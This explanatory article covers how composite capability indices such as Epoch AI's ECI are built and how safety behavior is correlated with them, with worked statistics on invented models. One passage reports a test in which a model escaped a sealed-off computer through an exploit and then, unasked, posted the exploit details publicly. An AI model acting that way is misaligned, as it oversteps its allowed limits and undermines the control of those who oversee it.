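# Composite capability indices as predictors of AI safety behavior

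## Why plot safety behavior against a capability score

A composite capability index combines an AI model's results on many tests of ability into one number. Researchers build these indices mainly to track how fast AI is improving, but they also use them to study how safely models behave, usually with a scatter plot. Each dot is one model. Its horizontal position shows the model's capability index, and its height shows how often the model did a particular thing in a safety test, such as refusing to help plan a cyberattack or admitting that it had failed at a task. Researchers then fit a straight line to the dots.

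Researchers plot safety behavior against a capability score to find out whether a safety problem goes away by itself as models become more capable. If higher safety scores mean better behavior, a steeply rising line suggests that ordinary progress is already shrinking the problem, and a flat or falling one suggests that someone will have to work on it separately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison systematically, computing how closely scores on each of many safety tests followed general capability across dozens of models. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary of that work by adamk, Ren and colleagues, adamk described the underlying question as "Which safety issues will persist with scale?", where scale means bigger models, more data and more computing power. Safety research may have only a small budget, and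 adamk and colleagues would rather not spend it on problems that ordinary progress will solve anyway.

### What the two axes measure

The horizontal axis shows a capability index, a single number for each model computed from its scores on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A prominent capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. The highest score as of November 2026 was 174, by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart,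 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Combining benchmarks is worthwhile because each one eventually saturates, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated.

The vertical axis shows safety behavior, meaning what a model tends to do in situations where it could cause harm, deceive someone or resist correction. Researchers often call such a tendency a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes propensity, what a system "tends" to do, from capability, what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that has a strong ability to match staff to tasks but lets age or gender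 influence who gets which responsibility. The system could find the best allocation, but its bias prevents it from doing so.

A quiz will not measure safety behavior. Petrova and Burden (2026) point out in *Pressure Reveals Character* that a model may answer correctly that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has bad consequences. They therefore wrote and collected 904 scenarios that put a model under pressure, with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who push back over several turns. Another AI model graded each response from 1 to 5 against written criteria.

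The axes also differ because more capability is by definition better performance, while a system can have too much or too little of many tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15), and both a reckless system and an overcautious one will miss it. Similarly, a model that refused every request would have a perfect record on harmful ones but be useless. Readers therefore need to know exactly what the vertical axis measures before interpreting an upward slope as an improvement.

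### Correlation, with five invented models

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. Suppose a laboratory has tested five models and knows each one's capability, how often it admits to having failed a task, and how many weeks of safety training it went through.

| Model | Capability index | Admits failure (% of trials) | Weeks of safety training |
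|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 130 | 40 | 2 |
| C | 140 | 70 | 4 |
| D | 150 | 60 | 3 |
| E | 160 | 80 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average capability (140) by its difference from the average admission rate (60%). Model A is 20 below the average capability and 10 points below the average admission rate, so its product is +200. The five products add up to 800. With the same spread in each column, they would add up to 1,000 if the points lay exactly on a rising line, so the correlation is 800/1,000, or 0.8.

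Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, here 0.64. Without capability scores, the best guess would be 60% for every model, and the squared errors of the five guesses would total 1,000. Guessing from the fitted line cuts that total to 360, a reduction of 64%. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between a general alignment score and the ECI across 19 models, and the same calculation gives their figure of about 52%. "Explained" is a statistical term here and does not imply causation.

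The correlation also doesn't measure how steep the line is. In the table, ten more points of capability go with an admission rate eight percentage points higher. If the admission rates ran only from 58% to 62%, with the same relative spacing, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the line would be almost flat and the more capable models would be barely more honest than the others. The commenter nostalgebraist made a related point under the post by adamk and colleagues, and adamk agreed that how much safety scores vary between models deserves separate attention.

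Spearman's correlation uses only the rankings. It measures how closely the order of the models by capability matches their order by honesty. For the table, it is also 0.8. The two correlations differ when one point is far from the rest. If model A were a much older system with an index of 60, Pearson's correlation would drop to 0.56, while Spearman's would stay at 0.8 because the rankings would not change. This makes Spearman's correlation useful when it is unclear whether a ten-point difference means the same at the bottom of an index as at the top. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's.

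Five models are very few. There are 120 ways to assign these five admission rates to the five models, and eight of them produce a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in 15. Real panels (the sets of models in a study) are bigger, though often not by much.

The more capable models in the table also had more safety training, which may fully explain why they were more honest. A partial correlation checks for this by removing from both capability and honesty whatever each shares with a third measure, then correlating what remains. Weeks of training correlate at 0.9 with both capability and admitted failures. The formula subtracts the product of those two correlations from the original correlation, which leaves 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01, and divides by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. (When the two correlations with the third measure, r₁ and r₂, differ, the divisor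 is √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).) The result is about −0.05, so after controlling for training, more capable models are no more honest than weaker ones.

Another commenter on the post, shash42, suggested that more capable models may score better on safety simply because they came out later, when companies had more safety research to draw on. adamk accepted that the correlations don't establish causation and that they depend on which models and benchmarks are included. Partial correlation can control for a third factor only if that factor has been measured, and outsiders rarely have measurements of safety training. Even with them, if safety training had risen in perfect step with capability, no calculation could separate their effects.

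### Why an index and not a date, a compute figure or one test

A capability score separates strong and weak models that companies release at the same time. Release date would be a simpler horizontal axis, since it is widely known and needs no statistics, but it would place those models together. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and in Epoch AI's data their high-effort versions have ECI scores of 149.6 and 138.8. Epoch AI also estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the gap between the two models equals about nine months of frontier progress.

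Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, comes closer to capability. But developers often keep it secret. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate it for only 21 of their 26 chat models. The same amount of compute also produces more capability as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier, though the estimates for different model families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Where the figures are available, compute can be a good substitute for a capability score. Among base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants, adamk and colleagues report a correlation of 96% between the two.

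A single benchmark, even a good one, covers too narrow a range of capability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K but 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. If GSM8K were the horizontal axis, every model stronger than GPT-4 would be crowded near the right-hand edge, while on FrontierMath most models from before 2025 would sit at or near zero. An index links such tests through the models with scores on more than one of them, so a single graph can show several generations.

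Ho and colleagues also tested whether their index predicts a measure outside it, the time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when an AI model can complete it at a set success rate. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but it had data for only about ten models, and high figures are more likely with so few. These results are decent evidence that the index captures something broader than the typical benchmark does, but they aren't evidence about conduct, because the time horizon also measures ability.

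The simplest argument for using a capability index is that the question is how safety behavior changes with capability. Release date and training compute are only proxies for capability, and both also reflect other things that changed over the same years.

### Why behavior might follow capability, up or down

Some bad behavior is just incompetence. A model that misreads a request, or forgets a warning twenty steps into a task, can do damage without any tendency to misbehave, and a more capable model should make such mistakes less often. For this reason, Ren and colleagues expect more capable systems to cause fewer random accidents. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer through long tasks, reports that models that follow instructions better also tend to act more safely, although openly downloadable models still relied on unchecked assumptions. Windows on Theory's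 *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) claims more broadly that models have become better aligned on multiple measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Capability also widens the range of things that can go wrong. In a test at Anthropic, a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several public websites. A weaker model with the same inclinations would have failed at the first step and never reached the point of posting anything. Completed misconduct can therefore rise with capability even if models' tendencies stay the same. There can also be almost no relationship between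 the two. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.07 between capability and misaligned messages in a trading simulation with twelve models.

Even if safety behavior improves with capability, the vertical axis shows only how often models misbehave, and harm also depends on other factors. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up far more dangerous climbs. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, often works in ways that a casual overseer can't follow, and earns enough trust that people watch it less.

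Even as a record of rates, the graph has three problems. When the benchmarks behind an index saturate, the index places the strongest models less precisely, so the slope is least certain at the high-capability end, which people care about most. When the mix of benchmarks changes, models can trade places. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167). And when a safety test partly measures ability, or its scores feed into the index, the two axes will correlate whether or not capability affects how a model behaves.

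## How a capability index turns many benchmark scores into one number

A capability index usually starts from a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. Most of the cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every test. Researchers have several methods for reducing the table to one number per model, and these differ mainly in what they assume about a score and how they handle missing scores.

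### Averages and principal components

An average is the obvious place to start. Suppose three invented models take two tests.

| Model | Test X (%) | Test Y (%) | Raw average | Average of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 10 | 35 | −1 |
| Q | 70 | 50 | 60 | 0.5 |
| R | 80 | 30 | 55 | 0.5 |

Q's raw average is five points higher than R's, even though each won one test and came second on the other. Q leads only because scores on test Y are twice as spread out as those on test X, so winning test Y counts for twice as much. Standardizing corrects for this by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread (10 points on test X, 20 on test Y). R's 80% on test X becomes (80 − 70)/10 = 1, and its 30% on test Y, which is average, becomes 0. The mean of the two is 0.5, the same as Q's.

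Missing scores can distort the average. If R had no score on test Y, its average would be based on test X alone and rise to 1, the highest in the table. A model could therefore rank higher because it was not tested in its weaker areas. Analysts can avoid this by keeping only models and benchmarks with no missing scores. This works when one team tests a panel of similar models itself, but it works badly across several years because few benchmarks suit both the oldest and the newest models.

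The first principal component is also a weighted sum of standardized scores, but its weights are calculated from the data to spread the models out as far as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win. Benchmarks on which the same models do well get large weights. For example, if a math test and a coding test correlate at 0.8, and a writing test correlates at only 0.2 with each of them, the weights are 0.67 for math, 0.67 for coding and 0.30 for writing. The resulting number captures 63% of the variance in the three tests. A plain average doesn't provide this percentage, which is useful because a low value means that a single number leaves a lot out.

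Ren and colleagues built their capability scores this way. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also applied the method to nearly the same data that the ECI uses. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variance in his analysis, and the first corresponded roughly to what their own index measures. So the choice between these methods may matter less than one might expect, at least when the table of scores has few enough gaps to use both. However, an average and a principal component both treat every percentage point on a benchmark alike, so going from 40% to 50% adds as much to a model's number as going from 89% to 99%.

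### Ratings from head-to-head votes

LMArena, a public website, does without benchmarks altogether. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. From a large number of votes the site computes a rating for each model on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that voters prefer the first is

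1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Fitting the ratings means finding the numbers that make the actual votes most likely. Only the differences between ratings affect these probabilities, so adding 500 to every rating would leave them unchanged.

Ratings have no maximum, because a stronger model can keep beating the current leader as long as voters can tell the difference. This reliance on voters' judgment is also a weakness, because voters may reward a pleasant tone or a longer answer, and someone who can't tell which of two proofs is correct adds mostly noise. The method is also expensive. Ho and colleagues point out that it needs a supply of human votes, whereas their own approach reuses existing test results. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style leaderboards out of the ECI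 because its formula accepts only scores between 0 and 1.

### The formula behind the ECI

The ECI keeps the idea of a contest but makes the benchmark the opponent. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess puzzles, which can have Elo ratings just as players do. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m should get right, between 0 and 1.
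- C_m is the model's capability, the number the whole exercise is meant to produce.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply the expected score rises around that point. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a shallow slope.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

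Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped curve because they assumed that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except where a benchmark is so hard that every model scores 0% or so easy that every model scores 100%. They expected gradual bends between these stretches, and the logistic function is a convenient curve that has them.

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 2, but the easy one has a difficulty of 0 and the hard one a difficulty of 2. A model with a capability of 1 is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so it should score σ(2) = 88% on the first and σ(−2) = 12% on the second. A model with a capability of 2 should score 98% and 50%, respectively. The extra unit of capability adds 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. Under this formula, going from 89% to 99% on any benchmark takes about six times as much extra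 capability as going from 40% to 50%.

Slopes on the published ECI scale look much smaller because an ECI point is a small unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
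| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating two models with index scores near 145, but WeirdML is useful over a much wider range.

### From scores back to capability

In practice researchers have the scores and want the capability. Turning the formula around gives

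C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α,

where s is the score and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 88% on the easy benchmark gives 0 + 1.99/2, or about 1. A score of 12% on the hard one gives 2 − 1.99/2, also about 1. The two benchmarks agree.

Real scores rarely agree so well. Suppose another model also scores 88% on the easy benchmark but 27% on the hard one. The easy score implies a capability of 1.0 and the hard score implies 1.5, so no single value produces both. Least squares chooses the capability with the smallest total of squared differences between expected and actual scores. Here it is about 1.46, much closer to 1.5 than to the midpoint of 1.25. Near that level, raising capability by 0.1 raises the expected score by nearly four points on the hard benchmark but only one on the easy benchmark, so the hard score gives more information about the model's capability. Epoch AI describes the ECI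 as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, and this weighting comes from the fit rather than being set by hand.

The difficulties are also unknown at the start, but they can be estimated from models that took more than one benchmark. If both slopes are 2, a model that scores 88% on one benchmark and 12% on another shows that their difficulties are two units apart, whatever the model's own capability. If a weak model took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, and a strong one took only the hard benchmark and scored 88%, their capabilities are 0 and 3, with the easy benchmark's difficulty set to 0. The two models can therefore be compared even though they never took the same test, which a plain average would not allow.

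Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some came from Epoch AI's own test runs and the rest from outside sources. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark under different settings, they used the highest. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the squared errors stop shrinking, which takes a few seconds.

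The program also applies a mild penalty to large values, a standard technique called L2 regularization. Without it, the capability estimate for a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would grow without limit, because a higher estimate always brings the expected score closer to 100%.

Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. When a model has only one or two scores, a lucky run or a benchmark that happens to suit it can make its estimate very inaccurate. When they relaxed the rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates.

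On average, the formula explained 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. One number per model therefore captures much of the variation in scores, even though models with the same capability can have quite different strengths. Epoch AI has since added more benchmarks, and the ECI drew on 41 as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

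### Whole benchmarks in place of single questions

The formula comes from item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The "item" is usually a single question, marked right or wrong, but in the ECI it is a whole benchmark. For example, Ho and colleagues entered each model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 16,000 questions across dozens of academic subjects, as a single percentage.

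The ECI uses overall benchmark scores because many benchmarks publish nothing else. Requiring answers to individual questions would have excluded those benchmarks and much of the range in difficulty that makes a long comparison possible. Using overall scores was probably the right choice, but it means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight, even though no model had answered a new question. The 2025 fit also gave a score from a few dozen questions as much weight as a score from MMLU's 16,000. Epoch AI presents the ECI as an application of item response theory, which is accurate for the formula but only loosely accurate for the data, because the theory is normally applied to answers to individual questions.

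### Pinning the scale

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. In the example with difficulties 0 and 2, adding 10 to both difficulties and to every model's capability keeps all the differences the same, so the expected scores don't change. They also don't change if we double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. A model at 1 moves to 2, the difficulties become 0 and 4, the slope becomes 1, and the expected scores are still 88% and 12%. We can't distinguish these versions with any amount of data, and two fits on slightly different data might end up on different scales.

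Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by fixing one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a 2019 test of common sense in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous sentence refers to. Choosing another reference benchmark made very little difference to the estimates. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

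For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, which puts GPT-4 at 125. Epoch AI refits everything as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. So far the scores haven't changed much. Ho and colleagues list capabilities for 15 other notable models, and converting these to ECI points gives values within 2.3 points of those Epoch AI was publishing in September 2026. A study that plots behavior against the ECI should still give the date of the scores it used.

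Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory the step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as the step from 140 to 150. Under the formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, ten more index points multiply a model's odds (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall) by e^0.8, or about 2.2, wherever the model starts. This spacing follows from the choice of the logistic curve, so equal steps may not match anyone's idea of equal progress. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores held back from the fit. The data therefore order the models fairly well without establishing how far apart they are.

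### The Bayesian revision

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model but kept the same formula for the expected score. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to be able to compare models directly.

Least squares finds the one set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits the scores. A Bayesian fit estimates how plausible each possible set is, given the scores. A computer then draws thousands of sets at random, picking more plausible sets more often. Each draw is a full version of the index, with a capability for every model. The ECI that Epoch AI reports for a model is its average capability across the draws, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

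A calculation like this needs a prior, an assumption about the unknowns before any data come in. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, so they favor no model over another, and release date, developer and training compute play no part. The calculation also needs a description of the noise in the scores. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, σ_b, which the fit estimates along with everything else. Around an expected score of μ, the standard deviation is

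2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)).

For a benchmark with a noise level of 10 percentage points, actual scores typically differ from an expected score of 50% by about 10 points, but from an expected score of 90% by only about 6. Results on a noisy benchmark count for less than they did under least squares. The noise follows a beta distribution, which excludes scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

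To enter the index, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after normalization, whereas any four scores used to be enough. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores. WinoGrande no longer has a special role in the fit, which now sets the average difficulty of all benchmarks to 0 and the geometric mean of their slopes to 1. Each draw is then converted to ECI points using the same two reference models as before.

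On a scatter plot, the credible interval is a horizontal bar through a model's dot. If the formula and the priors are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies on the bar. The two reference models have no bars because every draw puts them at exactly 130 and 150. Their test results are as noisy as other models', but that noise is included in the other models' bars, which show positions relative to the reference models.

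The bars differ greatly in length. In the table that Epoch AI was publishing in September 2026, which may predate the Bayesian fit, the interval for GPT-5.1 ran from 148.6 to 150.8, and GPT-4's ran from 120.8 to 130.1. StableLM, a small model from 2023, scored 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. Some intervals are lopsided. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. A dot far from the others has the most influence on the slope of a fitted line, so if a panel includes a few very weak old models, the dots with the least certain positions may largely determine the trend.

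One model can lead another in every draw even when their error bars overlap. Suppose three draws put model A at 160, 163 and 166 and model B at 158, 161 and 164. The ranges overlap, but A leads by two points each time. Errors are often shared in this way because the scores of two models tested on the same benchmarks both shift when the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks shifts. The share of draws in which A leads gives the probability that A is more capable, a direct comparison that the older method lacked. For safety trends, a researcher with access to the draws can likewise compute the correlation once per draw and see how much it varies. In both cases, the spread covers only uncertainty within the formula, so it doesn't reflect a poor choice of benchmarks or a skill that the benchmarks miss.

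### Which results depend on the units

The slope of a trend depends on the units of the index. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the WinoGrande scale. The same progress is about 13 points a year on the ECI scale.

The table uses the five invented models from the previous section to show how changing only the scale on the horizontal axis affects a safety trend. Their rates of admitted failure stay the same.

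| Horizontal axis | Values for models A to E | Slope (percentage points per unit) | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 120, 130, 140, 150, 160 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| WinoGrande scale | 1.39, 1.81, 2.23, 2.65, 3.07 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A scale that doubles with every 5 ECI points | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Expected score (%) on an easy benchmark | 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

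Moving from the ECI to the WinoGrande scale only stretches and shifts the axis, so the slope changes from 0.8 to 19 points of honesty per unit while both correlations stay the same. The larger slope describes the same relationship, though it sounds far more impressive. To interpret a slope, the reader needs to know how big a unit is and how far apart real models are on the scale.

The other two scales change the relative spacing between the models. The doubling scale is realistic, since a gain of five ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. It places model E far to the right and the other four close together. The easy benchmark, with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale, places the strongest models close together instead. Pearson's correlation drops in both cases, because dots that lie near a straight line on one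 scale lie near a curve on another. Spearman's correlation stays at 0.80 because none of these scales changes the order of the models.

A different curve fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic one, so a Pearson correlation with the ECI depends partly on which curve was chosen. Spearman correlation avoids this problem by using only the models' ranking, but it treats neighbors half a point apart, whose order may be pure noise, the same as neighbors 20 points apart. Both are easy to report, and a large difference between them is a reason to check for a few outlying models or a curved trend.

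## What saturated benchmarks do to the index and to the trend

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI is almost flat at both ends, so a small error in a score near 0% or 100% becomes a large error in the estimated capability. This matters most for the strongest models, because many of their scores are close to 100%.

### How much a score reveals at each point on the curve

If a model's expected score is p and its measured score is off by a small amount δ, the capability calculated from that score is off by about

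δ / (α · p(1 − p)),

where α is the benchmark's slope. The bottom of the fraction is the steepness of the curve at p. With a slope of 1, an error of one percentage point costs 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 units of capability at a score of 50%. At 98% it costs 0.01/0.0196, or about 0.5 units, which is 13 times as much. The table also gives the cost in ECI points for ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the two benchmarks compared in the previous section.

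| Score | Slope 1 (units) | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 (ECI points) | WeirdML, slope 0.08 (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 98% | 0.51 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

The curve is symmetric, so a score of 2% is as uninformative as one of 98%. Near the ceiling, measuring a score too high also shifts the estimate more than measuring it too low by the same amount. With a slope of 1 and a true score of 98%, a measured score of 99% raises the estimate by 0.70 units, while 97% lowers it by 0.42.

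In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini both scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, although their index scores were about 120 and 126. The GSM8K results alone would not have shown that difference.

Assuming the same δ everywhere makes the formula exaggerate the problem a little, because chance usually moves scores less near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points when the expected score is 50%, but by only 1.4 points when it is 98%. Again with a slope of 1, the resulting errors in capability are 0.2 and 0.7 units, so the estimate at 98% is between three and four times less precise, rather than 13 times. The noise in the Bayesian version of the ECI shrinks near the ends in the same way.

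In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, a model that scored 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath would have an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and one that scored 95% would be at 176 ± 4. The post assumes constant noise but warns that this works poorly in the tails. If the noise shrank as in Epoch AI's model, the margin at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than double the margin at 50%.

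Test designers can postpone saturation by spreading the questions from easy to hard. According to the same post, this makes the results noisier because few questions are then at the right difficulty for any particular model. Adding questions is the only way to improve precision for models at every level.

### What harder benchmarks fix, and what they leave

The usual remedy for saturation is to add harder benchmarks, such as the mock AIME after GSM8K and then FrontierMath. A strong model's position on the index then depends mainly on tests where it scores in the middle of the range, and its near-perfect results on old tests have little effect on it.

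The link between the old and new benchmarks can be weak, however. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second, so each was on or near a flat part of both curves. The distance between the two benchmarks therefore depends mostly on other tests of intermediate difficulty that connect them. Each link adds some error, so the gap between a 2023 model and a 2026 model is harder to measure than the gap between two models of the same generation.

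Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Suppose the best model has scored 5% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 15 ECI points above that model if the slope is 0.2, and 29 points above it if the slope is 0.1. A model ten points weaker would score 0.7% with the first slope and 1.9% with the second, a difference of less than one question on a 50-question test. Until some model does reasonably well, it is hard to tell from the scores whether a benchmark is slightly too hard for current models or far too hard.

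The lopsided errors probably contribute to the overestimate of difficulty. If a model's true score is 2%, scoring 1% by bad luck raises the estimated difficulty by more than scoring 3% by good luck lowers it. The estimates should improve as stronger models appear, but this may shift the positions of models already in the index. The strongest models, at the right-hand edge of a safety plot, are the most exposed to these shifts because they are the ones with informative scores on the hardest tests.

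Faulty questions distort the index near the top of a benchmark's score range. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores could level off below 100% for this reason, but their formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model approaches 100%. With a slope of 0.21, two models that would score 90% and 99% on the sound questions are 11 ECI points apart. With the faulty questions included, they score 85.5% and 94%, and the formula gives a gap of only 5 points for the same difficulty and slope.

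One could fix this by giving each benchmark its own maximum. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, refits the index with four separate skills and already gives each benchmark a minimum for guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam. It proposes maximums as a next step, so that the fit would recognize saturation for what it is and not mistake it for extreme difficulty. The expected score would become

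floor + (ceiling − floor) · σ(α(C − D)).

A benchmark's ceiling is hard to find. If the best models are stuck at 94%, the remaining questions may be faulty or just hard, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Old benchmarks also stop getting new results. In the same analysis, the eight benchmarks that best define one of the four skills, older question answering, had no scores from any model released after mid-2024. Most of the models tested had already reached about 90%, so it makes sense not to spend money testing newer ones. But the index then relies on the assumption that newer models would also score near the top.

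### Perfect scores and where to clip them

A score of exactly 100% implies infinite capability, so the Bayesian ECI clips it to 99.9%. Tim H reported in November 2026 that the index is sensitive to this choice.

Under Epoch AI's published noise model, how much a perfect score reveals about an AI model's ability depends heavily on where that score is clipped. Suppose an AI model answers every question correctly on a benchmark with a noise level of 10 percentage points, and we want to know whether its expected score is 98% or 95%. If perfect scores are clipped to 99%, the result favors 98% by odds of 1.4 to 1. The same answers favor 98% by 7.6 to 1 with a clip at 99.9%, and by 40 to 1 with a clip at 99.99%.

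On a 25-question test where chance is the only source of noise, the noise is also 10 points at an expected score of 50%. A model with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly gets a perfect score 60% of the time, and one with a 95% chance does so 28% of the time. A perfect score should therefore favor the stronger model by about 2.2 to 1. Clipping to 99.9% makes a perfect score on such a short test count as much stronger evidence than it is. Real benchmarks have other sources of noise, so no single clipping value will be right for all of them.

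Moving the clip closer to 100% tends to raise the estimated capability of models with perfect scores, lower the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks they aced, or both. How far a model's estimate moves depends on its other results. Epoch AI's requirement of at least four scores between 10% and 90% should limit the shift, because those scores constrain the estimate. Still, models with perfect scores tend to be the most capable in the panel, so a study of safety trends would benefit from repeating its analysis with a different clip to check whether the slope holds.

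### How error in the index flattens a safety trend

Random errors in measured capability make a safety trend look weaker than it is. Suppose four models have true capabilities of 150, 150, 160 and 160, and admit their failures in 50, 50, 70 and 70% of trials. Honesty then rises by two percentage points per point of capability. If the index is off by four points for each model and reads 146, 154, 156 and 164, the honesty rates stay the same but the capability scores are more spread out, so the fitted slope drops from 2 to 1.2.

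Statisticians call this attenuation. When the errors have nothing to do with true capability or with behavior, the slope shrinks on average by the factor

λ = var(true) / (var(true) + var(error)),

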